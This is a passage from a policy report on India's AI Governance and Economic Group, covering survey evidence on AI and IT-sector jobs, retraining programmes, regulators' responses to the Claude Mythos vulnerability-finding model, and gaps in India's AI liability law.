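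Task lists from abroad cause a similar problem. Eloundou and colleagues scored American occupations in 2023, when AI models could do much less than they can now. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras has called for research specific to India, according to Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026). Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the group's expert committee, has headed the centre, so the group should be able to get advice on this easily.

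The centre's researchers separate four levels that people often confuse: the task, the job, the occupation and the labour-market outcome. They drew on Indian evidence from fields including law, sanitation and software. In every job they studied, employers had changed the work by giving people AI tools, moving tasks around or creating new roles. In some of these jobs, AI had taken over most of the skilled work and left people mainly to check the results. A score for a job's exposure to AI wouldn't by itself show whether this checking work still paid a decent wage.

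### What has happened at IT companies

The most detailed Indian evidence comes from the IT industry. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues wrote *AI and Jobs* (2026) for the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in Delhi. They surveyed 651 respondents at IT companies in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI, which sells AI to such companies, supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with OpenAI staff.

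Asked whether AI had changed how many workers they were hiring, 65% of respondents said they were hiring fewer and 24% said more. The effect differed by seniority:

| Level | Employment fell over two years | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Middle | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior | 14% or less | 82% | 14% or less |

Respondents also named the work that AI was phasing out across the industry, most often data entry and clerical work (227 mentions), ahead of manual software testing (105) and entry-level programming (95).

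More surprisingly, demand had risen most for some of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. Mishra and colleagues took this as a sign that AI mainly helps skilled technical staff. They acknowledged that the rise in demand may instead have come first, with companies adopting AI earliest where demand was already growing fastest.

The team concluded that total employment in the industry was still growing. Their survey is weak evidence for this, since it measured the direction of change and not the number of jobs. Most of the departments that respondents considered heavily affected by AI had also shrunk slightly. The government's Periodic Labour Force Survey, a large household survey, is stronger evidence. It found that employment in computer programming, consultancy and related work rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24.

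That rise is remarkable, since large IT companies were hiring less at the time. IT workers are a small group in a national household survey, so part of the rise could be sampling error. The number of software developers and analysts grew, while the number of IT managers and technicians fell. The figures end in mid-2024, before AI agents that can write and test whole programs became common.

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) uses figures from 13 listed IT companies for 2010 to 2025. It compares companies whose business lines are highly exposed to language models with less exposed engineering companies. After 2022, annual headcount growth fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at the highly exposed companies but stayed near 7.7% at the engineering companies.

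The statistical result is less clear than those averages. With all the data, the estimated effect of exposure on hiring was close to zero and imprecise. It was larger and statistically significant only in the better-quality data. Thirteen companies is also a very small sample for this kind of analysis.

Layoffs at the largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, show how hard it is to identify a single cause. In July 2025 it announced it would cut about 2% of its staff, roughly 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch between employees' skills and the available work, and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. Its headcount fell by almost 20,000 in the three months to the end of September. The cuts hit the grades that had done comparatively well in ICRIER's survey.

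Indian IT companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when customers moved their business online. Revenue growth at the listed companies then fell from double digits to single digits in 2023–24 and 2024–25, so they would probably have hired fewer people even without AI.

The study of 13 companies partly addresses this problem. A general slump should have hurt the engineering companies too, but their hiring held up. However, they often have different customers, such as car makers, whose demand may have been stronger. ICRIER asked managers directly about AI's effect on hiring, but their answers are opinions, and managers may find AI a more flattering explanation than lost contracts. Its question on entry-level jobs didn't mention AI, so weak demand could account for much of that decline.

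AI has probably reduced hiring of new graduates, but nobody has shown by how much. The AIGEG could get a better answer from the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which runs the retirement scheme for formal workers and has records of their ages and employers. Researchers could use these records to compare young and older workers at the same company, much as Brynjolfsson's team did with American payroll data. The organisation belongs to the labour ministry, which has no seat on the AIGEG.

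### Beyond the IT industry

Most Indians work with their hands, which should limit the direct effect of language models. For this reason, Goldman Sachs expects India to lose fewer jobs to AI than other countries, though it sees a growing effect on services, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026). In October 2026 the World Bank estimated that AI affected 4% of Indian jobs, a smaller share than in richer countries, according to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

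Even 4% of India's workers is more than 20 million people, several times the number in the IT industry. However, "affected" can include workers who simply have a new tool, not only those who lose their jobs. The indirect effects are harder to count. A cook who works for three software engineers in Bengaluru would score close to zero for exposure to AI, but she could lose most of her income if they lost their jobs.

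The available forecasts are too broad to plan with. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) said that the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or create up to 4 million new opportunities, depending on what India does. This is a useful argument for acting early, but a range of 5.5 million is of little help to a state government deciding how many training places to fund in 2027.

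Ministers and officials have tended to emphasise the gains. In May 2026 Vaishnaw said AI-related jobs were growing by 15–20% and that the IT industry had to transform, according to Rediff's *India's AI Job Market Sees 20% Growth* (2026). PIB's *AI@Work* (2026), a government paper published in February, cited World Bank findings that the AI-related share of job advertisements in South Asia rose from 2.9% to 6.5% between January 2023 and March 2025, and that AI jobs paid 28% more. Most of the new jobs were well-paid office jobs in cities, so they do little to help workers such as data-entry clerks in small towns.

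Young graduates may be most at risk. NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus*, a government note on a session at the February AI summit, cites international evidence of early signs of pressure on younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The IIT Madras researchers reached a similar view of India, according to Deshmukh (2026), a translator who summarised The Hindu's coverage of their paper. They pointed out that junior staff learn judgement by doing routine work such as checking simple contracts. If AI does that work, companies need another way to train the people who will later supervise it.

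The researchers didn't know whether companies would redesign junior jobs around checking and correcting AI or hire fewer juniors. They also found that existing surveys don't show whether new roles, such as handling the customer problems that AI can't solve, are steady jobs or piecework. That matters for the transition plans because a worker who moves from a salaried post to piecework may be much worse off.

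### Retraining and other help

Retraining is the government's main response so far. In April, officials said retraining would be a priority for the group and that consultations would identify the kinds of jobs affected, as Aryan reported. There is no public sign that they have begun. Labour minister Mansukh Mandaviya called in September for continuous reskilling and for dialogue between employers and workers, according to Business Standard's *Labour Minister Mandaviya calls for continuous reskilling amid AI boom* (2026). When Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper on AI regulation in October, he also spoke of skills and of leaving no section of society behind, Business Today reported.

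Several large programmes already exist, though the government designed none of the following specifically for people who have lost their jobs to AI:

- **FutureSkills PRIME**, run by MeitY and NASSCOM, offers courses in AI and other new technologies to IT workers and other learners. It had more than 2.5 million registered learners by February 2026, according to PIB.
- **SOAR** teaches basic AI skills to school students and teachers, and had enrolled 134,000 by December 2025.
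- **YUVA AI for All** is a free introductory course in 11 languages, with a target of 10 million people.
- **IndiaAI FutureSkills** supports 500 doctoral students and 13,000 other students, and pays for training laboratories in smaller cities.
- **The National Career Service** is a website for job searches, career advice and job fairs, run by the labour ministry, according to the Ministry of Labour and Employment (2026).

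Enrolment is a poor measure of success. At an earlier count, 1.86 million people had signed up for FutureSkills PRIME but only 337,000, or 18%, had completed a course, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI To Create New Job Opportunities as Over 8.6 Lakh Candidates Trained*. Some of the others were presumably still studying. The group needs to know how many people found better work afterwards, but the published figures for these programmes don't include that.

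Companies don't train enough people either. In ICRIER's survey, only 4% of respondents said their company had given AI training to more than half its staff in the past year. As obstacles to preparing their workforce, 70% mentioned a shortage of people with the right skills and 68% mentioned high costs and uncertain returns. Returns are uncertain partly because a newly trained worker can leave for a competitor, which is a good argument for sharing the cost through an industry fund or a public subsidy.

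The Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, already provides one such fund. An employer that retrenches a worker must pay 15 days' wages into it for that worker's reskilling. That amount won't support a family through a long course, and a typist who works from home for several small firms has no single employer to pay it. A transition plan for her would need some income support during training, but MeitY left limited safety nets out of the group's terms of reference.

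The finance ministry's economists proposed looking beyond office jobs. They wanted the government to map skilled occupations with too few workers, such as nursing, care of the elderly and advanced electrical work, and to help people move to where those jobs are. They also suggested paid apprenticeships that would count towards a degree and start as early as class 11, the second-last year of school. These ideas fit the group's roadmap well, because identifying threatened jobs does little for workers unless they also know where the vacancies are. But a 45-year-old accounts clerk may not want to retrain as a nurse, or may not be able to get into nursing school.

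### Can India slow adoption, and should it?

Mishra and colleagues are sceptical of the fears that led the finance ministry to propose setting the pace of AI adoption. They argue that earlier technologies, from steam engines to the internet, destroyed some jobs but created more. They expect AI at first to let companies do the same work with fewer people, especially in support departments such as finance and legal. As costs and prices fall, they expect customers to buy more and companies to hire again to meet the demand. If they are right, slowing adoption would delay the new jobs as well as the job losses.

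The team cautioned in its report that prices may not fall if a few companies dominate the market and keep the gains as profit. It also said that its conclusions might need revising if AI use expanded dramatically or if AI became as generally capable as people. AI has improved a great deal since the team finished the survey in January. Even if the long-run argument holds, jobs that appear in ten years won't support workers in the meantime.

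Of the industry respondents, 44% foresaw no major change in their workforce over the next two years, 28% expected growth and 27% expected cuts. When asked how government and industry bodies could help, they chose policy and regulation most often, ahead of training. They may want clear rules, but they are unlikely to be asking for AI to be held back.

Unions have concentrated on layoffs. After Tata Consultancy Services announced its cuts, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate asked the labour minister to intervene and argued that the company was breaking retrenchment law. The Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union also complained to labour officials. Their demands concern who bears the losses from change, and neither union had to oppose AI to make them. The group would have to settle that question however quickly companies adopt AI.

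The government may find it easier to influence what kind of AI employers use than how fast they adopt it. An economics paper covered in IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) argued that AI could increase job losses and inequality unless the industry shifted towards tools that complement workers. A public hospital, for instance, could buy software that helps its clerks deal with more patients instead of software that replaces them, though private companies would still choose whatever saves them the most money.

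## Claude Mythos and the risk to banks and other sectors

On 7 April 2026, six days before MeitY created the AIGEG, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Its programming skills let it find security flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

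Anthropic gave three examples, all of which the developers have since repaired:

- **OpenBSD**, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it from a distance.
- **FFmpeg**, which many programs use to process video, had a 16-year-old flaw. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.
- **Linux**, which runs most of the world's servers, had several flaws that together could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

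Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public, because the skill that helps a company repair software could also help a criminal break into it. It first wanted to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs. In the meantime it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The 11 partners it named were all American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations with access had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

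Indian banks and telecom companies use much of the same software, so they would benefit from the repairs. But they also run their own programs, and at first they couldn't use Mythos to check them.

### What Indian authorities did in April and May

The Reserve Bank discussed the model with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England in April, according to NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos*. The Reserve Bank's preliminary view was that Mythos could speed up the discovery and misuse of software flaws. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's instant payment system, UPI, and a few banks were seeking early access. By 17 April, the payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, the parent of Paytm, had also asked Anthropic for access to test their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic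 for Access to Mythos* (2026).

Indian rules were one obstacle to such tests. Anthropic ran the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States, but a 2018 Reserve Bank rule requires payment companies to store their transaction data only in India. A company could avoid this problem by testing its software with invented customer records, but it would still have to show a foreign firm how its systems work.

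On 23 April Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and Vaishnaw met the banks. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented and told the Indian Banks' Association to develop a joint mechanism for responding to attacks, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She told banks to hire the best available security specialists and immediately report anything suspicious to the authorities, including CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. She also suggested that banks and agencies share threat information in real time. After the meeting she said India needed "something new, something far more versatile", Outlook Business reported in *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat, directs banks to boost defences*. Her instructions were sensible but mostly familiar, and the official account of the meeting gives no deadlines.

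CERT-In followed on 26 April with a "high-severity" advisory on advanced models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). On 25 May, it published a much more detailed plan for companies in every sector, the *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The plan recommends that companies fix flaws within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already using them against essential systems connected to the internet. It recommends fixing other critical flaws within one to three days and high-severity ones within five.

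The Reserve Bank told banks and other firms it regulates to finish a board-approved assessment of the gaps in their defences, along with a dated action plan, by the end of June, as Kawale and Panda reported in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (2026). Deputy Governor Swaminathan J said the Reserve Bank was "fully prepared", but he said this before the assessments were due, so he could hardly have known how well prepared all the banks were.

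In telecoms, Communications Minister Jyotiraditya Scindia called an unscheduled meeting with companies and academics around the end of April. The companies were to bring action plans to a second meeting, according to TelecomLive's *AI models raise telecom cyber threat concerns in India*. TelecomLive's *Telcos step up vendor checks as Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ flags new cyber risks* reports that Bharti Airtel was already asking its suppliers what they needed to fix.

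There is no public record of an instruction from the power ministry specifically about Mythos. The power sector has had its own incident-response team, an arm of CERT-In, since April 2023, and there are six more for areas such as transmission and renewable energy, according to Construction World's *Centre Strengthens Cybersecurity Framework Across India’s Power Sector*. The Central Electricity Authority had also issued binding cybersecurity regulations by the end of August, according to KPMG's *What the CEA's 2026 cyber security regulations mean for the power sector* (2026). But the authority had been drafting them since 2025, so Mythos can't have been the original reason for them.

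### Why one flaw can expose many banks

Banks buy much of their most important software from a few suppliers. Infosys, for example, sells Finacle, a widely used system for keeping accounts and processing transactions. In May, Infosys was testing its software against Mythos in a secure environment and working on repairs for Finacle, according to officials cited in Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Tata Consultancy Services was also running tests. Testing by suppliers was probably more useful than having each bank search for flaws separately, because one repair by a supplier can protect all its customers.

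If 20 banks run the same version of a program, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to use it against all 20. The supplier has to write the fix, and each bank then has to test it with its own systems and install it. Once the fix is public, attackers can use it to locate the flaw, so the banks that install it last are in more danger than before.

If each of the 20 banks independently has a 95% chance of installing the fix on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one bank is late.

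Old software makes this worse. Banks have added to some of their systems for decades, and the people who wrote the first parts may have retired, so a small repair can break something that nobody remembered was connected to it. Banks also can't easily shut down a payment system to test repairs, because customers use it day and night. They used to be partly protected because few people had the skill and patience to search old code for flaws. AI models greatly reduce that protection. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that these models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and develop a way to exploit it from months to hours.

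CERT-In addressed the suppliers on 10 June. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026) asks them to tell customers about serious flaws immediately and give them a list of each product's components, so that a bank can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. CERT-In also suggested how quickly suppliers should produce a fix if attackers could probably use AI to exploit the flaw:

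| Severity of the flaw | Ordinary computer systems | Industrial systems, such as power plant controls |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Emergency release | 7–15 days |
| High | 7 days | 15–30 days |
| Medium | 14 days | 30–60 days |

For a high-severity flaw in banking software, the supplier could take seven days to write the fix and the bank another five to install it, so the bank could follow CERT-In's advice and still run the flawed program for 12 days. The bank should isolate the system or restrict access during that time, but that is difficult when thousands of branches use the program. Power companies could wait a month for a fix, because a faulty repair to a plant's controls could cause a blackout.

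The deadlines are only indicative. CERT-In said customers may audit their suppliers, but it set no penalty for a late fix. Banks with enough bargaining power can put the deadlines into their contracts.

A payments executive told Kawale and Panda that UPI admits only approved participants, which limits the risk, and that companies have always had to find and repair flaws. The executive said the real change is that they now have to install repairs extremely quickly.

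### Did Mythos prompt the group?

MeitY signed the order creating the group within a week of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and ten days later the group's chair was at the finance minister's meeting on the new threat. The dates suggest a connection, but Mythos could have caused the group's creation, hastened it, or only influenced how people described it afterwards.

Claude Mythos almost certainly didn't cause MeitY to create the AIGEG. The two bodies that MeitY merged into the group had both been publicly proposed by January 2026, and MeitY took the wording of the group's nine tasks from those proposals. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* gives the Guidelines and the Economic Survey as the reasons for creating it. The file number on MeitY's order dates from 2023, which suggests that officials were adding to existing work. The order doesn't mention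 Mythos or cyber risk, only "emerging risks" in general, a phrase that also comes from the Guidelines.

The membership also suggests that the group wasn't designed in response to Mythos. Such a group would presumably have included the Reserve Bank and the power ministry, but MeitY gave neither a seat. The official account of the 23 April meeting doesn't mention the group either, although this would have been an obvious first job for it. Singapore responded directly to the new models on 15 April with an advisory telling organisations how to protect themselves, and CERT-In issued the Indian equivalent on 26 April.

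The best evidence of a connection between Mythos and the group is the seat for the National Security Council Secretariat, which was not on the Guidelines' suggested list. MeitY may have added the seat because of Mythos, but this is weak evidence because the government already had many other reasons to want a security official in the group, including deepfakes and India's dependence on foreign AI.

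The possibility that Mythos hastened the order is harder to rule out. The Guidelines set no date for creating the group, so MeitY could have had a draft ready and signed it sooner because of the news. The minister may equally have acted that week for unrelated reasons. Dated drafts from MeitY's files would settle the matter, especially if they showed whether the security seat was included before 7 April, but none are public.

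There is also little sign that Mythos shaped the first reports on the group. The news agency story that Rediff published on 16 April described the group as a body to steer national AI strategy. Later that month, IAPP covered the group's creation at length without mentioning Mythos, and focused more on the regulators missing from the group. People who connect the group with Mythos are probably doing so in hindsight, because the same minister dealt with both in the same fortnight.

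### How the risk has changed since the spring

Access to such models has widened since April. On 6 October Anthropic announced that qualifying security professionals could apply to use its most capable models, including a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1. The programme has three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work.

This should help more companies check their own software. But Anthropic warned in April that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, so banks can't rely for long on developers restricting their models.

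Attackers don't always need a restricted model. In its May plan, CERT-In warned that AI tools could let even untrained people launch sophisticated attacks on a large scale, and that attacks would become more autonomous.

On 9 October CERT-In warned about a campaign it calls Crafty Falcon, in which attackers use AI to make fraudulent transfers. Its targets include lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). CERT-In issued a second warning in early November because the attacks had escalated. The attackers were using publicly available AI tools and often struck at weekends and on holidays, according to Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026). In several cases they returned to companies that knew about their weaknesses but hadn't fully fixed them.

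In April, officials mainly worried about unknown flaws. Crafty Falcon suggests that slow repair of known flaws is at least as urgent, and banks don't need access to Mythos to work on it. The Reserve Bank took this approach in its advisory of 19 October. It told financial firms and their suppliers to treat a system as compromised after a break-in or password leak until a forensic review clears it, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Advisory Calls for Forensic Clearance After Credential Exposure, Report Says* (2026).

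The government nevertheless kept trying to get Mythos. By mid-June Anthropic had extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, but payment companies were still waiting for approval. In July S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said talks with Anthropic and the US authorities were continuing and that American export limits were an obstacle, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). CERT-In had meanwhile set up a "war room" to look for flaws with other models. Officials estimated that these offered about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, though it isn't clear how they measured this.

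CERT-In had access by early November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced the model. IT ministry sources said the agency would experiment slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). It is using limited data in an isolated environment. This is a reasonable precaution for an agency that may have to expose weak points in Indian systems to a foreign company's model, but most banks will have to wait as a result.

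By 6 November, telecom officials had held three or four rounds of talks with operators and infrastructure companies about AI-led cyber attacks, according to Business Standard's *Telecom ministry, carriers working on preventing AI-led cyber attacks* (2026).

### What is left for the group to decide

Most of the urgent decisions belong to bodies that already have legal powers or technical staff.

| Decision | Who can take it |
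|---|---|
| Make a company report an attack within six hours | CERT-In, under the Information Technology Act |
| Make a bank assess and improve its defences | Reserve Bank |
| Set security rules for telecom and power companies | Department of Telecommunications; Central Electricity Authority |
| Negotiate access to a restricted foreign model | MeitY, with the foreign ministry where other governments are involved |
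| Choose which sectors' software the government should test first | Nobody clearly; the AIGEG could |
| Decide how far essential services may depend on one foreign AI company | Nobody clearly; the AIGEG could |

The AIGEG shouldn't try to manage attacks. An attacker can empty accounts within hours, and a committee of ministers and senior officials can't meet every time CERT-In finds a serious flaw. MeitY also doesn't seem to want central control of security rules. Its sources told the Free Press Journal that sector regulators should go ahead with their own AI guidelines, because rules could be tighter for critical infrastructure without burdening everyone else.

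The group could be more useful in helping decide which software to test first with Mythos, since CERT-In can test only a little at a time. Candidates could include Finacle, UPI and the power grid's control systems. CERT-In knows which of these is easiest to attack, but the choice also depends on how much a failure would harm the economy and national security. The AIGEG's members from the finance ministry, the telecom department and the National Security Council Secretariat could help judge that harm. The group would have to invite the Reserve Bank and the power ministry.

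The group could also take up India's dependence on foreign AI, on which its members' interests differ. NPCI, which wanted Mythos to check its systems for flaws, is now building an AI platform on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Mathrubhumi's *NPCI building AI platform on Claude as India pushes wider enterprise adoption*. The platform may well improve the payment system, but American export limits delayed India's access to Mythos, so the group has good reason to ask what NPCI would do if it lost access to Claude and whether it has tested a replacement.

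There is no public sign that the AIGEG has discussed Mythos, Crafty Falcon or a testing order for essential software. The finance ministry, the Reserve Bank and CERT-In took the known decisions in their own names.

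## Holding AI companies to account, and the move towards an AI law

Two of the AIGEG's nine tasks are to issue guidelines that hold AI companies accountable under Indian law and to study whether that law needs amending. Because the group can't punish anyone, its guidelines can only be enforced through existing laws. Those laws deal much better with companies that carry other people's content than with companies that build AI models. Since June 2026, ministers and officials have said that India may need a new law.

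### What the Information Technology Act requires

*India's AI Legal Crisis* (Outlook India, 2026) pointed out that the Information Technology Act of 2000 has no provisions on AI, machine learning or decisions by algorithm. The Act still applies to AI companies because it covers all computer systems. The most important part for them is Section 79, which gives intermediaries a safe harbour. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. To keep this protection, the network has to follow the government's rules and remove unlawful material when a court or an authorised agency orders it to.

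Parliament wrote this protection for companies that carry other people's words without choosing or changing them, but a chatbot composes its own answers. If it falsely tells a user that a local doctor has lost her licence, no third party wrote the libel, so the developer looks more like an author than a carrier. However, the user's question prompted the answer, and the Act defines intermediaries broadly enough to include many services that handle users' messages.

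In the parliamentary session that began in July 2026, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, the AIGEG's vice-chair, replied for MeitY that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and the relevant provisions, IAPP reported. That answer is probably legally correct, but it gives developers little guidance. Only intermediaries get the safe harbour and have to follow the rules, so a victim of a company that isn't an intermediary has to find some other law that the company has broken.

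MeitY also uses the safe harbour to pressure companies. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June, MeitY gave it three days to explain why the feature shouldn't lead to action under Section 79, according to IAPP. MeitY also asked WhatsApp to hold the feature back in India until consultations were finished. Such a threat works on a messaging company, which could face many lawsuits without its safe harbour, but is much weaker against a model developer that may not have one.

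In March 2024 the ministry took a more direct approach and told platforms to get the government's permission before offering insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Startups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement in a new advisory, which the legal publisher Chambers dates to 15 March. It was never clear that an advisory could impose such a requirement.

### The 2026 rules on synthetic media

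India's first binding rules written specifically for AI came into force on 20 February 2026, according to CMS. MeitY added them to the existing rules for intermediaries. They cover realistic pictures, sound and video that people make with AI, including deepfakes, and they have four main requirements:

- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or authority. They previously had 36 hours.
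- Intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic media must label the results and attach hidden data that helps to trace their origin.
- The same intermediaries must take technical steps to stop people from making illegal material, such as sexual images of someone who hasn't consented.
- Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and use technical means to check the answer.

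By June, MeitY had also proposed that labels be clear and continuous, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). In August, the government listed the new rules and shorter deadlines among its measures against deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows who the rules apply to. A man uses an app to clone the voice of a candidate in a local election, then posts a recording in which she seems to insult her own voters. A small company built the app on a voice model that a foreign developer had published for anyone to download.

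| Who | What the law requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The man | Not to impersonate or defame the candidate | The police have to find him |
| The social network | Label the recording; remove it within three hours of an order | Thousands of people may hear it before anyone gets an order |
| The app company | Label recordings and block illegal uses, if it is an intermediary | It may deny that it is one |
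| The model's developer | Probably nothing specific | It is furthest from the harm, but could have built a hidden marker into the model |

Krishnamurthy (2026), a lawyer at AK & Partners, describes India's approach to liability as based on control. The principle is sensible, but in this case four parties each control something different. The developer decided what the model could do and gave up most of its control when it published the model. A rule that considered only who had control at the time of the recording would never hold the developer liable.

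The rules also do not cover text. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it, there is no deepfake to label, and an order to remove the answer would come too late.

Courts have filled some of the gaps for people who can afford a lawyer. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing over ethanol in fuel. The judges also asked why the platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material without a court case, IAPP reported.

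### Data protection, consumer law and copyright

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027. From then on, a company that decides why and how to use people's data will generally need their consent or another ground listed in the act. It will have to keep the data secure, report breaches and, in many cases, correct or erase data on request. The Data Protection Board will be able to fine it up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees for poor security. The act also covers foreign companies that use personal data to offer goods or services in India.

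These duties suit a chatbot company's customer accounts fairly well but are much harder to apply to training data. The act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which makes it harder to control the copying of web pages for AI training, according to Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026). If a woman posts her own photo on an open web page, a developer can probably use it. If her cousin posts it without asking her, the exemption may not apply, but software that copies millions of pages can't distinguish the two cases.

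Erasure is also difficult because a trained model doesn't store a customer's details in one place, as a database record does. The developer may have to retrain the model or filter its answers, and users might get around the filter. The act also covers only personal data, so it doesn't help someone who loses money because of a chatbot's bad tax advice.

Consumer and criminal law can apply to misleading AI content, impersonation and automated fraud, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). However, the Consumer Protection Act excludes free services. Someone who pays for a chatbot could complain to a consumer commission about its tax advice, but a user of the free version might not be able to.

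The courts have gone furthest in judging what AI developers do in copyright cases. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. The court took the preliminary view that the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception covers storing ANI's reports to train a model. It also found that ANI hadn't shown that ChatGPT substantially reproduced its reports.

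In December 2025, the government's own committee on AI and copyright had proposed a different approach, under which developers could train on published works without asking but would have to pay royalties. The committee promised a second paper within two months but still hadn't prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). If the court confirms its view in a final judgment, the government will probably need to amend the Copyright Act before it can make developers pay. The AIGEG is supposed to study legal gaps like this one, which involves two ministries.

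### From "no new law" to a promised one

When MeitY released the Guidelines in November 2025, its secretary, S. Krishnan, said innovation was the priority and legislation would come only when necessary (Gupta, *AI regulation in India when necessary, says IT secretary; innovation current priority*). On 16 December he said he preferred to avoid a new law because "we are a country with many laws" (The Week, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, 2025). Three days later, the government told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could deal with AI, and that it didn't need a single law for all sectors at that stage.

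Signs of another view had already appeared. Two days before the Guidelines came out, Financial Express (2025) ran the headline "New AI law to be modelled on IT Act". The December statement also left room for a change, since it applied only to that stage.

In late April 2026, the unnamed officials who expected the AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework told Aryan that the framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, wherever it is based. One official said the rules for internet companies weren't enough because AI raised different problems. The officials also spoke of regulatory sandboxes that products "must not overstep". A sandbox normally relaxes the rules for a supervised trial, so they may have meant fixed limits instead.

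Vaishnaw, the minister, said much the same in public six weeks later. In an interview that exchange4media covered on 10 June, he said "there is a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world so much since 2000. On 3 July Krishnan said existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, which MeitY had dealt with through new rules under old acts. But he now thought "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Six days later he announced that drafting would begin.

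So Vaishnaw's statement on 23 October that AI's risks warranted a law was less of a turning point than it seemed. EconoTimes noted that he didn't say what had prompted the change. Krishnan had given a partial explanation in July, when he spoke of new threats at a cybersecurity event, three months after Claude Mythos alarmed the banks. SuperKalam's *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes*, a summary for exam candidates, lists deepfakes and AI agents among the reasons. The government probably didn't change its mind because of a single event.

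The AIGEG's role in this is unclear. The April report suggests that officials linked the group to a law before the minister called for one in June, but neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan said the group had recommended it.

### What MeitY was considering in July

On 22 July The Indian Express reported that MeitY was considering a separate AI act instead of adding to the Information Technology Act. No draft bill accompanied the report, as Anantam IAS's *India’s Emerging AI Law* pointed out, so the government could still drop any of the ideas in it.

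One was to require consent for synthetic media that uses a person's face or voice. That would be stricter than the current rules, which require only a label for a harmless deepfake. It would help an actor whose face appears in an advertisement she never agreed to. But a satirist is unlikely to get a politician's consent for a mocking video, so the law would need exceptions for satire and news, and courts would have to decide what those exceptions cover.

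MeitY was also considering limits on the autonomy of AI agents and on the data they may keep. An agent that books train tickets, for example, might need its user's approval before spending more than a set amount. The ministry was studying Singapore's framework for AI agents as a possible model, according to Vision IAS. Singapore's framework is voluntary, so it can recommend "meaningful" human control and leave the details to companies. An Indian law that punished companies for failing to provide such control would have to define it more precisely.

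A third idea was to consult the Reserve Bank and SEBI on sandboxes for risky AI in finance and public services. Both regulators already run sandboxes for financial products. A bank could use one to test an AI lending agent on a few hundred volunteers, with a supervisor watching and a plan to compensate anyone the agent treats unfairly.

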